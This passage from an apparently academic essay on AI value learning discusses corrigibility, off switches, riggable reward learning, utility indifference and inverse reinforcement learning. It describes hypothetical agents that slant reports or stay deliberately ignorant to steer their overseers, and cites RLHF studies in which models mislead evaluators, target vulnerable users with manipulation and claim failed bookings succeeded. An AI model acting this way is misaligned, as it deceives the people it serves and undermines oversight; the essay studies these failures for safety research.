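One reply to these objections is to give the machine a broader prior. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied robots that infer a person's preferences from her orders. Robots obeyed too little when their models left out something the person cared about, and obeyed more when their models included extra, irrelevant features. This is because such a robot follows an order only if some set of preferences in its model would make that order the best one. If no function in the mine robot's pool gives graves any value, an operator's order not to drill through a wall because there is a grave behind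 it will look like a mistake to the robot.

A broad prior helps most at the beginning. In the simulations, robots became less obedient as they learned, until they followed only the orders that were actually best. Milli and colleagues consider this desirable when the robot's model is correct, because a robot that always obeys can never do better than the person commanding it. They recommend erring on the side of obedience while models remain unreliable. Carey doubts that a broad prior can be enough, because no machine can reason about every possible value function, and the shortcuts it uses would have to be free of serious errors.

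Defenders of moral uncertainty can also answer that fully updated deference is a problem only if the machine is learning the wrong values. Arbital accepts that a machine certain to learn the right values could safely improve itself as fast as possible. But a designer who was sure of that would have little need for an off switch. Uncertainty about values protects people from mistakes that the machine can recognise as possible, while it still has more to learn from those people. To protect against other mistakes, the machine would have to believe that its conclusions would be worse than people's even after it had considered all the evidence, including their attempt to stop it. Nobody has shown how to build an agent that believes this without revising its conclusions.

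Other researchers make deference independent of moral uncertainty. Carey favours a small shutdown module, simple enough for programmers to verify, that works even if the rest of the system is faulty. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) treats obedience and access to the off switch as separate values that rank above the machine's task, so no degree of confidence in the task can outweigh them. It also proves that obedience and benefit are logically independent, so a machine can accept every shutdown command and still do more harm than good. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) offers a way to modify any goal so that the agent accepts shutdown and does not interfere with the switch. It objects that the off-switch result requires a machine that already tries to maximise a person's utility, which nobody knows how to guarantee.

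*The Veto Variable* (2026) conjectures that machines will usually treat their goals as settled, though it acknowledges serious rival conjectures. In that case, human intervention would hinder machines rather than inform them, and the theorem about deference would not apply.

Binding obedience also has a drawback when the person giving orders is badly informed. An operator who has not heard about the injured sixth miner might order the mine robot to bring down the roof. A robot with a binding rule would have to obey, whereas one that defers only because it is uncertain could give the order less weight. The best remedy may be for the robot to tell the operator about the miner and wait for an answer, if the water leaves enough time. Garber and colleagues prove that if a machine can report everything it observes to a rational person who shares its goals, it can always defer to her without any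 loss.

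## How a machine can distort its own moral learning

The mine robot may have a reason to withhold information from its operators. Under its designer's evidence rule, the robot's best option without an instruction is to bring down the roof, which has a mixture utility of −2.6. If the operators instruct it never to kill, its best option is to do nothing, which has a mixture utility of −0.5. The instruction therefore raises the best utility it can get by 2.1 points. The robot can make the instruction more likely by describing the injured miner in the upper tunnel and not mentioning the five below, who would drown if the robot did nothing.

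The evidence rule treats the instruction as a sign of what is right, even though the robot caused the instruction. Armstrong calls this motivated value selection. When an agent acts on its values while still learning them, the values it already has give it preferences about what it learns next. It could influence the answers without lying, by asking its questions when people are tired, wording them in a leading way, or picking the examples most likely to draw out the answer it prefers. Trolley problems would suit this purpose because people react differently to pulling a lever and pushing a man. In extreme cases, the agent could bribe or threaten the person who answers, or take over the communication channel and answer itself.

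### Staying ignorant on purpose

In the Cake or Death problem, Armstrong's formula gives the agent a reason to ask its programmers which function is correct when either answer is equally likely. Now suppose the agent, which can still bake one cake or kill three people, has worked out from earlier observations that they will say "cake":

Asking: 1 × 1 = 1

Not asking: 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 3 = 1.5

The agent doesn't ask, and kills three people. It knows what the answer would be, but its credence in "cake" stays at 0.5 until it hears the answer. Armstrong calls this the sophisticated Cake or Death problem and compares the agent's ignorance to plausible deniability.

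If the agent could instead make three cakes or cause one death, asking would score 3 points and not asking 1.5. The agent would then give up to 1.5 points to hear the word "cake", and those points could represent serious harm to people.

Good's theorem does not rule this out, because the answer gives the agent no new information. Asking only moves the agent into a world that the mixture utility scores differently.

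### Conservation of expected ethics

Ordinary beliefs are not open to this kind of manipulation. Suppose the mine robot has a credence of 0.5 that the sixth miner is alive, and is about to check a heat sensor. There is a 0.4 chance of a warm reading, which would raise the credence to 0.95, and a 0.6 chance of a cold one, which would lower it to 0.2. The average is 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.5, the credence it started with. This holds for any hypothesis h and any observation that will turn out to be either o or not-o:

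E[later P(h)] = P(h | o) × P(o) + P(h | not-o) × P(not-o)

= P(h and o) + P(h and not-o) = P(h)

An agent that follows Bayes's rule can expect to change its mind, but it cannot expect to change it in a particular direction. If it knows what it will believe tomorrow, it should believe it today. Armstrong proposes the same condition for moral learning and calls it conservation of expected ethics. For every utility function u and every action a,

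E[ P(C(u) | a) ] = P(C(u))

where C(u) again means that u is the correct function. An agent that knows its programmers will say "cake" must then already have a credence of 1 in "cake". It bakes one cake whether or not it asks, so it gains nothing by staying ignorant. If it doesn't know the answer, it can still learn, because an even chance of moving to 0 or to 1 leaves the average at 0.5.

The mine robot's evidence rule breaks this condition. The robot lowers its credence in utilitarianism to 0.1 if the operators give the instruction and leaves it at 0.6 if they stay silent, so its expected credence is below 0.6 whenever they might give the instruction. If the chance of the instruction is 0.4, the robot would have to raise its credence to about 0.93 after silence to keep the average at 0.6. If a slanted report from the robot raised that chance to 0.9, and the robot still moved to 0.93 after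 silence, it could lower its credence only to about 0.56 after the instruction, which means giving less weight to advice that it had prompted.

Keeping the average fixed is not enough. Suppose the agent can make three of an easy option or one of a hard option. It doesn't yet know whether cakes or deaths are the easy option, but will find out before it acts. If it learns nothing about morality, it will make three of whatever is easy, which is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If a reliable source offers to tell it that "the moral value is the hard one", it will refuse to listen, because after hearing this it would make one of the hard option, which is worth only 1.

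Cake is as likely to be hard as easy, so the agent's expected credence in "cake" is 0.5 whether or not it listens. The first condition therefore holds. What the agent can change is its credence given a particular fact. If cake is easy, listening lowers its credence in "cake" from 0.5 to 0. Armstrong therefore requires the balance to hold given any fact h:

E[ P(C(u) | h, a) ] = P(C(u) | h)

Listening to the source would leave the agent with no credence in whichever option is easy, so it must also have none if it doesn't listen. It makes one unit of the hard option either way, so it has no reason to avoid the source.

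An agent that meets this stronger condition looks for moral information only to make better decisions. If it could not affect the world, it would be indifferent to whether its values changed. Programmers might prefer an agent that seeks out its values, at least at first, but a bonus for learning would bias its search. The agent might then avoid anyone likely to contradict its earlier teachers, because hearing them would undo some of what it had learned.

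Armstrong doesn't know how to build an agent that satisfies the condition and suspects that the condition may be too strong to be useful unless it covers fewer facts. As it stands, the designer's evidence rule would have to account for every connection between ordinary facts and what people might say about morality.

### The child who asks a parent

In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) study the problem in a more general setting. Their reward functions score complete histories, as Dewey's utility functions do. A learning process is a rule that takes a complete history and assigns a probability to each reward function. The environment determines what the agent will observe after each action, and the agent has a prior over possible environments.

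They define three properties:

- *Uninfluenceable.* The environment alone determines how probable each reward function is, and the agent's history matters only as evidence about which environment it is in. In symbols, P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h), where R is a reward function, h a complete history and μ an environment.
- *Unriggable.* The reward function that the agent will learn on average, Σ_h P(h | π) × [ Σ_R P(R | h) × R ], is the same for every policy π, and remains so at each later point in the history.
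- *Riggable.* The agent can change that average by what it does.

Their example is a child who will become either a banker or a doctor and asks one parent which to choose. The child treats the answer as final. The banker function is easier to satisfy, so it gives a reward of 10, while the doctor function gives 1. Whether the process is riggable depends on what the child believes about the parents:

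| Prior | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | Learning process |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | 0.5 | 0.5 | Uninfluenceable |
| All four combinations of answers are equally likely | 0.5 | 0.5 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 1 | 0 | Riggable |

Under the first prior, the parents already favour a particular career, and the child can find out which by asking either of them. Under the third, the child chooses a career by choosing whom to ask, and so learns hardly anything.

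Under the second prior, the child's choice of parent still influences which career it learns is right, even though the odds are the same whichever parent it asks. In one possible environment, the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". If the learning process were uninfluenceable, this environment would determine the probability that each career is the right one. But a child who asks the mother becomes certain of banking, and a child who asks the father becomes certain of medicine, so both careers would need a probability of 1 in the same environment, which is impossible.

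### A chess player that prefers to lose

An agent can reverse the results of an unriggable learning process. Armstrong and colleagues imagine an agent about to play chess. If a coin lands heads, the agent will play white and be rewarded if white wins. If the coin lands tails, the agent will play black and be rewarded if black wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two reward functions without changing which side it plays.

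The chance of a reward for white's victory is 0.5 with or without the swap, so the process is unriggable. But after a swap, the agent earns its reward when its own side loses. Losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent makes the swap. The same weakness appeared when the moral option was the hard one. The average stays the same, but the agent changes which reward function goes with which situation.

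Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, and Armstrong and colleagues prove a partial converse. For any unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable one with the same expected reward function after every complete history, and therefore the same best policies, though constructing it may require a larger set of possible environments.

In the career example under the second prior, the four environments are enough. If both parents would say "banker", the correct function becomes 1.5 times the banker function minus half the doctor function. If both would say "doctor", the weights are reversed, and if they disagree, each function gets a weight of one half. When the mother says "banker", the father may or may not agree, and the average over those two cases is the banker function.

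The negative weight means that in some environments the new process penalises success as a doctor, which nobody intended. For the chess player, the larger set includes environments in which how the coin lands depends on whether the agent makes the swap. An uninfluenceable process with the same best policies would therefore also have the agent lose on purpose. A designer who proves that a machine cannot influence its learning still has to check that it learns sensible values.

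### Choices that are worse on every reward function

A riggable learning process can also lead an agent to choose an action that is worse under every reward function it might learn. Suppose the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", and asking the mother loses the agent one point under either reward function. Asking her then scores 9 instead of 10 under the banker function and 0 instead of 1 under the doctor function. The agent still asks her, because it compares the 9 points it would get under the banker function after asking her with the 1 point it would get under the doctor function after asking the father.

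Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty. They prove that an agent that follows a best policy never does this if its learning process is unriggable. They also prove that a process is riggable if and only if some relabelling of its reward functions would make the agent sacrifice reward with certainty. A relabelling replaces the reward functions with others but keeps the structure of the learning process.

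The simplest relabelling adds a constant to one function. Suppose both careers are worth 10 points and asking the mother still deducts one point. The agent asks the father and sacrifices nothing. Subtracting nine points from every score on the doctor function would not change the behaviour of an agent that had only this function, but the learning agent now compares 9 with 1 and asks the mother again.

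The mine robot has the same problem, because an arbitrary zero point determines which way it manipulates people. Subtracting five points from both deontological scores does not affect which action is better at any fixed credence. But the best available mixture utility becomes −4.6 without the instruction and −5.0 with it, so the robot, which previously had an incentive to get its operators to forbid killing, would now try to keep them from doing so.

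### Asking what would have happened

An envelope can illustrate the remedy that Armstrong and colleagues propose. If the agent has to maximise the reward function that somebody put in an envelope an hour ago, it cannot influence which function that is. If it has to maximise the function that will be in the envelope in an hour, it can write its own. The remedy is to specify the function that would have been in the envelope in an hour if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still put its own message in the envelope, but it learns nothing from doing so about what would otherwise have been inside.

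The same approach can make any learning process uninfluenceable. The designer picks a default policy π, and the agent uses the reward function it would have learned by following π, whatever it actually does:

P(R | μ) = Σ_h P(h | π, μ) × P(R | h)

Armstrong and colleagues tested this in a small gridworld version of the career example. Money lies one square north of the agent and a stethoscope one square south. The father is one square west and the mother two squares east. The money is worth 10 on the banker function, the stethoscope is worth 1 on the doctor function, and each turn normally costs 0.1. An agent that asks neither parent gives each function a probability of one half. The counterfactual agent's default policy is to go to the mother, so for that agent the correct function is whatever she would say. The researchers also used her answer to score the standard agent:

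| What the parents would say | Counterfactual agent | Standard agent, by its own estimate | Standard agent, by the mother's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 9.9 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Both "doctor" | 0.9 | 4.9 | −0.1 |
| All four combinations equally likely | 5.0 | 5.2 | 2.45 |
| Both the same, either equally likely | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, both agents know that the mother will say "banker". The counterfactual agent goes straight to the money, while the standard agent first walks to the mother to ask, even though it already knows her answer. In the second case, the standard agent avoids both parents so that it can keep valuing the money. In the third, the standard agent asks the father because he is closer, and so pursues the wrong career whenever the parents disagree.

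These results illustrate the theory but do not independently test it, because the researchers decided in advance that the mother was right. Nothing makes her a better judge of careers than the father. The default policy's only advantage is that it prevents the agent from choosing its teacher to suit itself.

The repair also makes a machine harder to correct. Armstrong and colleagues write that a learning process will almost certainly be riggable if people can modify it while it runs. Designers must therefore specify an uninfluenceable process carefully in advance, down to what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". The researchers hope future work will find processes that are almost unriggable but easier to specify and change.

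### Indifference to a change of values

Another approach lets people replace the agent's values but removes its reasons to care whether they do. Armstrong adapted it from his earlier proposal for an AI that is indifferent to whether a shutdown signal gets through. The agent maximises one utility function, u, until a signal tells it to maximise another, v. The signal passes through a random device that has a tiny chance of blocking it for good. If the signal gets through, the agent's utility becomes

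v − E(v | the change happens) + E(u | the change is blocked)

plus any constants left over from earlier changes. The second term takes away whatever the agent expects to gain by adopting v, and the third pays it what it would have expected had it kept u. If it expects 4 points from v and would have expected 10 from u, its new utility is v − 4 + 10, which has an expected value of 10. It therefore expects 10 points whether the change happens or not.

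Armstrong proves that such an agent acts only on u before the change and v afterwards, and gains nothing by encouraging or preventing the change. It is also indifferent to which new function it receives. This applies only to changes made by the approved route, so the agent may still resist attempts to alter its values in other ways. The method is easier to specify than conservation of expected ethics because it does not require a probability distribution over values, but without one the agent no longer weighs rival moral views against each other.

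The agent plans as if its values will never change, which leads to odd decisions. Suppose it can gain 5 points on u now, or 6 points on u after its values change from u to v. It waits for the 6 points, but by then it maximizes only v and doesn't collect them.

An indifferent machine will also destroy anything it will value later if doing so brings a slight gain now. A robot that will spend tomorrow treating injured miners might use up every bandage today to patch a leaking hose one minute sooner. Armstrong says indifference requires this behaviour but concedes it may be undesirable.

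Armstrong, Soares and others identify further problems in a joint paper. An agent that is indifferent to changes in its values has no reason to protect the equipment that makes those changes possible, and might take it apart for materials. It might also build other agents that lack such equipment. Designers would need to give the agent a separate reason to keep itself correctable, and that reason could stop it from being indifferent.

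### Models trained on approval

Many of today's language models learn from human approval, though they do not calculate whether to ask a question as Armstrong's agents do. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare a model's answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their preferences. Training then makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. If a developer repeats this with ratings of each new version, the process is riggable in the sense used above, because each version's answers affect the reward function used to train the next.

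A model can win approval by misleading the people who judge it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave people three to ten minutes to check a model's answers to reading and programming tasks. RLHF did not make the model better at the tasks, but it raised the rate at which people accepted wrong answers by 24.1% on the reading task and 18.3% on the programming task. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) similarly reports that after RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses received the top rating for satisfaction, an increase of 48%, but the model also used more empty rhetoric, weasel words and unverified claims.

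Models can also learn whom to influence. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, repeatedly retrained models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, some of whom would reward harmful encouragement. Even when only 2% of users would do so, the models learned to recognise them from hints about their character and give them that encouragement, while behaving well with nearly everyone else. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed little or no change.

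Safeguards only partly worked. In one task, the simulated users could not see that a booking had failed, and the model learned to tell them it had succeeded. When Williams and colleagues filtered out training conversations that an AI judge flagged as harmful, the model instead learned to talk users out of booking. Adding safety data to the training improved scores on standard tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. When the researchers had a model write out its reasoning, it nearly always justified manipulation as for the user's own good, so a designer could not rely on its stated moral reasons.

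No real users took part in these experiments, and the researchers chose situations where they expected trouble. The results show that training can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often it happens in products.

Some evidence also comes from products. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing it three days after release. Among other changes, the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. Some expert testers had felt that something was off, but the company released the update anyway, partly because users in a trial had liked it.

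This may be a common danger, because people tend to like being agreed with. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than humans did. In experiments with 1,604 people, participants rated flattering answers as better and had more trust in the model that gave them.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training turns this preference into more agreement. In their idealised model, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(β × reward) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The number β measures how hard training pushes towards high rewards. Suppose a model agrees with a user's false belief in 40% of its answers, and the multiplier averages 3 for answers that agree and 2 for answers that correct the user. After training,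 the share that agree is

0.4 × 3 / (0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 2) = 0.5

The same rewards have less effect on a model that is confident of the truth. If the model had agreed only 2% of the time, they would raise the share to about 3%.

Shapira and colleagues then scored agreeing and correcting answers with publicly available reward models. For roughly 30–40% of the prompts that contained a user's mistake, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the others. So approval training does not always favour flattery, but it does so often enough to matter. In this experiment, the model exploited a bias already in the reward model and did not change anyone's feedback.

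Their remedy is to subtract just enough reward from agreeing answers to keep training from making them more common. In the example, this lowers the average multiplier for agreement from 3 to 2 and keeps the share of agreeing answers at 40%. The method needs a reliable detector of agreement, and a model may learn to exploit the detector's errors. It also applies only where the user's belief is false. This may work for arithmetic or history, but nobody can supply an agreed list of false moral beliefs.

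### When the person changes too

Conversations with a machine can also affect how people judge moral questions. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude models for signs that users might form false beliefs, hand over their value judgements or act against their own values. False beliefs were the most common problem, with severe cases in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In some conversations, Claude gave definite verdicts on the character of people in a user's life and advised the user what to do about the relationship, without asking what the user valued.

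In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk of any of these problems received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Users rated whole conversations, so it is unclear whether they would have preferred a different answer. Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Selecting the answers it scored highest had little effect on the problem across 360 artificial prompts designed to provoke it.

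A machine that changes what a person values may have no fixed answer to learn. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) adds the person's current reward function to the usual model of a decision process, so that each action by the machine can change that function as well as the state of the world. The paper shows that existing alignment methods may reward questionable influence as a result.

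Suppose a woman values time with her ageing father at 6 and a promotion at 4. After months of encouragement from an AI assistant, she values them at 2 and 9. Helping her win the promotion is a mistake by her old values but a success by her new ones, and she need not have been wrong about any fact at either time. Under the counterfactual repair, the assistant would use the values she would have had without it. That removes its incentive to change her values, but it would also make the assistant ignore her new values if she had changed her mind because of a good argument it gave her.

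## Whether human values can be inferred from behaviour

Even a machine that had no influence on people would have to infer their values from what they do and say. This evidence may never determine a single utility function, because the same behaviour fits many sets of values. Even if it did, people may still value the wrong things, and they are often unsure what is right.

### From actions to rewards

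In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent starts with a reward function and looks for a policy. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead infers a reward function from observed behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in 2000. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they wanted to model how people and animals learn, and to obtain reward functions that would let machines perform well in a particular domain.

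Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two uses of the method. An engineer who wants a machine to imitate a skilled driver can accept any reward function that produces good driving, but someone who wants to know what the driver values needs the reward function that describes those values. A machine meant to learn human values needs this too.

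Steinhardt and Evans describe a Bayesian version of IRL, which gives each candidate reward function R a prior probability and updates it on each action a_i that the person takes in a state s_i:

P(R | actions) ∝ P(R) × Π_i P(a_i | s_i, R)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and Π multiplies the probabilities of all the observed actions. To calculate these probabilities, the program needs a behavioural model, which describes how a person with a given reward function chooses. A common one is Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of an action is proportional to e^(β × Q), where Q is the action's Q-value and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option.

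Suppose a program assigns equal probability to two possibilities: a man values coffee one point above tea, or tea one point above coffee. If β is 1, he picks the drink he prefers 73% of the time. After he orders coffee three times, the odds that he prefers it are about 20 to 1. A value learner could update its credences in utility functions in the same way, using people's choices as moral evidence.

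Some ambiguity remains even if the person is perfectly rational and the program watches forever. Multiplying every reward by a positive number doesn't change which policy is best, and neither does potential shaping, which adds rewards that cancel out over time. Suppose a woman walks to work by the river or by the road, prefers the road by one point and has a discount factor of 0.9. Adding 900 points for turning onto the river path and subtracting 1,000 at the next step changes the value of that route by 900 − 0.9 × 1,000 = 0, so she still chooses the road.

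These ambiguities do little harm by themselves, because the altered reward functions still rank her policies correctly. Other ambiguities matter more. For example, her walks do not show how she would choose if the river flooded. Watching a rational person in enough different environments would remove this kind of ambiguity, but people are not perfectly rational.

### Any reward function fits any behaviour

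In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) explain a person's behaviour using two parts. The reward function R represents what the person wants. The planner p, which includes all the person's skill, biases and mistakes, turns R into a policy π, so that p(R) = π. A learner observes only the policy and has to infer both R and p.

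Once a learner knows a person's whole policy, meaning what the person would do in every situation, further observation cannot help. Even then, for any reward function, some planner would turn it into that policy. The proof takes one line, because a planner can produce the same policy whatever the reward function is.

Suppose Alice buys the restaurant meal and not the bed nets that would protect children from malaria. A sensible description might be that she wants both a good dinner and healthy children, but neglects the children because they are far away. Armstrong and Mindermann's three "degenerate" descriptions fit her choice just as well:

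| Planner | Reward for the meal | Reward for the nets | What Alice would be like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: buys the meal whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | She wants nothing and acts by reflex |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 | 0 | She wants exactly what she does and never errs |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 | 0 | She wants to avoid whatever she does and always fails |

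A machine that accepted the first description would have no reason to help her with anything. It would buy her more meals under the second and keep her out of restaurants under the third.

Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show how badly a machine might do if it cannot exclude any reward function. A policy's regret is the reward it loses compared with the best policy. The theorem states that whatever policy π the machine follows,

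max_R Regret(π, R) ≥ ½ × max_{π′, R} Regret(π′, R)

The right-hand side is half the greatest regret that any policy could have under any reward function. If the machine has to choose between the meal and the nets, and rewards lie between −1 and 1, the greatest possible regret is 2. Always choosing the same option could lead to that regret. If the better option is worth 1 and the other −1, tossing a coin gives an expected reward of 0, and so a regret of 1. No policy can guarantee a lower regret than this, although a machine that guesses well may have none.

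### Why a preference for simplicity does not help

Infinitely many scientific laws fit any set of measurements, and scientists choose among them partly by preferring simple ones. A learner could likewise prefer simple pairs of planner and reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description.

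Suppose the shortest program for the sensible description of Alice is a million bits long. A short instruction to apply the planner to the reward function turns this program into one for her policy. A few more instructions turn the policy into any of the degenerate pairs, for example by assigning 1 to whatever she does and 0 to everything else. If these additions take 300 bits, no degenerate pair needs more than 1,000,300 bits. The same reasoning works from any starting pair, including the simplest, so the degenerate pairs are always close to the simplest possible.

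Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible description is much more complex than the degenerate ones. A sensible description has to record how strong each bias is. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently stronger for chocolate than for wine. The description must also contain judgements about what counts as a mistake, which a person's policy does not determine. In another study, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways.

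The argument does not depend on this conjecture, because every sensible description of a person's values and planning has a mirror image that is about equally simple. The mirror-image Alice dislikes good food and wants the children to catch malaria, but her planner always pursues the opposite of what she wants. She therefore behaves just like the sensible Alice, and the program that describes her needs only two extra minus signs. Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not remove the problem.

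People sometimes act against their own wishes. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) describes a test in which children point to one of two trays of treats, knowing that they will receive the other. Three-year-olds often point to the tray with five treats and get two. A learner that assumed they were choosing well would infer that they prefer fewer treats.

Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a poker player who has a very strong hand and decides to stay in against an opponent who has been betting confidently. She may want to win money and judge from her cards that she is likely to. Or she may want to flatter her opponent by letting him win, and judge from his confidence that he has the better hand. In this situation the two reward functions are exact opposites.

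### Small errors in the model of human choice

Practical IRL programs avoid the degenerate descriptions by assuming a planner in advance, usually Boltzmann rationality or something similar. People don't choose exactly this way, so the assumption is always at least slightly wrong. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, study how much this error matters. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means both rank all policies the same way and 0.5 is already a very large difference.

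They prove that if a program's discount factor is wrong by any amount, however small, there is no guarantee that its error will be below 0.5. For example, suppose the program assumes a discount factor of 0.91 for the woman who walks to work, when her true factor is 0.9. It then cannot exclude a reward function that adds 910 points for turning onto the river path and subtracts 1,000 at the next step, because at 0.91 these cancel out. At 0.9 they are worth 910 − 900 = 10, so this function wrongly ranks the river above the road.

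Small errors about how actions change the environment can have equally large effects. An error in β is harmless because it changes only the scale of the rewards.

Skalse and Abate also prove that people with nearly opposite values can behave almost identically. For example, one walker might prefer the road to the river by a thousandth of a point, and another might prefer the river by the same amount. With β at 1, the first takes the road 50.025% of the time and the second 49.975%, so a slight error in measuring how often they take it could reverse the conclusion about which route each prefers.

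These are worst cases. A program could reject reward functions with huge rewards that cancel out, so a preference for simplicity may help here even though it does not rule out the degenerate descriptions. Skalse and Abate suggest such restrictions, but warn that the true reward function must remain among the candidates. In their longer paper, they also cite an empirical study by Chan and colleagues in which wrong behavioural models caused large errors that shrank as the models improved.

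A program may give no sign that its model is wrong. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that the reward function it infers is still well defined, but need not be the person's own. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who walks to a café that has already closed. A program that assumes she knew it was closed will infer that she wanted a walk.

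They also ran IRL on a person who has nine days to finish a tedious task and leaves it until the last day. One program assumed that she chose rationally apart from random noise, and after six days it gave a very high probability that she did not care about the task. Another allowed that she might give too much weight to the present, and it never gave a high probability that she did not care.

A correct behavioural model would not solve everything. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, consider hyperbolic discounting, which fits human behaviour better than a constant discount factor. In their example, a reward t steps away counts for 1/(1 + t) of its full value. Joining a gym costs 1 point, exercising at the next step costs 16, and the benefits after that are worth 30:

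Before joining: −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1

After joining: −16 + 30/2 = −1

A person who doesn't foresee this change joins the gym and then goes home without exercising. Skalse and Abate prove that in nearly every environment, even a complete record of such a person's behaviour fits multiple reward functions, which would lead someone with consistent preferences to act in different ways. A machine could therefore have an exact model of how she discounts future rewards and still be unable to infer what she would do if her preferences were consistent. Its designer would also have to decide whether it should serve the preference she had when she joined the gym or the one she had when she went home.

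### What people value and what is right

Armstrong and Mindermann call their theorem an instance of a problem David Hume raised in the eighteenth century. Hume argued that facts about what is cannot establish what ought to be without some further assumption. In the theorem, the facts are a person's behaviour and the "ought" is their reward function.

Even if a machine had a complete and accurate record of what everyone values, those values could still be wrong. In Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, Huck grows up in a slaveholding town and befriends Jim, who has escaped from slavery. A machine that had accurately learned the values of the town's white residents would have helped them catch Jim.

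In Armstrong's formula for a value learner, the designer bridges this gap by choosing P(C(u) | w), which sets how strongly people's behaviour counts as evidence that a utility function u is correct. No amount of behaviour can justify that choice. This objection has less force for someone who thinks morality is only what people value, but even then the designer has to decide which of a person's desires count. Sotala mentions a drug addict who wants a drug and also wants not to want it. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) describes a man who values smoking only because he believes it is nearly harmless, and leaves open whether an AI should help him smoke.

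### Learning from people who are morally uncertain

IRL usually assumes that people know what they want, but Alice is morally uncertain. Suppose the meal is worth 10 points to her on any moral view. She has a credence of 0.3 in a demanding view, on which the bed nets are worth 20, and 0.7 in a lax view, on which they are worth 2. The nets then have an expected value of 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 2 = 7.4, so she buys the meal.

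Alice's friend Clara has no moral doubts and simply values the nets at 7.4 points. As long as neither of them learns anything new about ethics, they make the same choices, and IRL assigns them the same reward function. That function describes Clara's values correctly, but it represents Alice's doubts as part of her values. If a sound argument for the demanding view exists, a machine designed to help Alice should tell her about it, whereas Clara would have no use for it.

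A program that watched Alice and Clara for longer might tell them apart. Alice may read moral philosophy, ask her friends for advice and give more to charity after hearing a good argument, while Clara has no reason to do any of this. But knowing that Alice is uncertain doesn't reveal which moral view is correct, and if she never finds out, her behaviour can't show it.

Her behaviour is even less informative if she handles uncertainty badly. If she always follows her favourite theory, buying the meal shows only that the lax view is her favourite. She would make the same choice even if the nets were worth 2,000 points on the demanding view.

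*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies how to infer rewards from someone who is still learning, and notes that earlier work on imperfect human choices assumed that a person's policy stays fixed. Its approach could work well for a new driver, who soon notices mistakes, but people often don't notice their moral mistakes. For example, a diner who ignores distant children may never see what happens to them.

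### Supplying the missing assumptions

People regularly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and their judgements often agree. Since Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to people too, they must share some beliefs about rationality and likely values that they did not get from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these beliefs normative assumptions. They propose building them into machines, and do not conclude that human values are unknowable.

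Suppose a designer thinks it 1,000 times more probable that Alice pursues what she wants than that she always pursues the opposite. Both descriptions fit her behaviour equally well, so observing her leaves the odds at 1,000 to 1. The machine's confidence that she does not want the children to fall ill therefore comes entirely from the designer's assumption.

Few people would object to that assumption. Others are harder to agree on, such as whether Alice's neglect of distant children is a bias or reflects what she really values. A utilitarian would probably call it a bias, but someone who believes in special duties to family and neighbours might not. A designer who settles the question in advance decides part of the moral dispute that the machine was supposed to be uncertain about.

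Assuming that people are irrational can also be dangerous. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a machine trying to maximise an irrational person's reward would take control away from that person.

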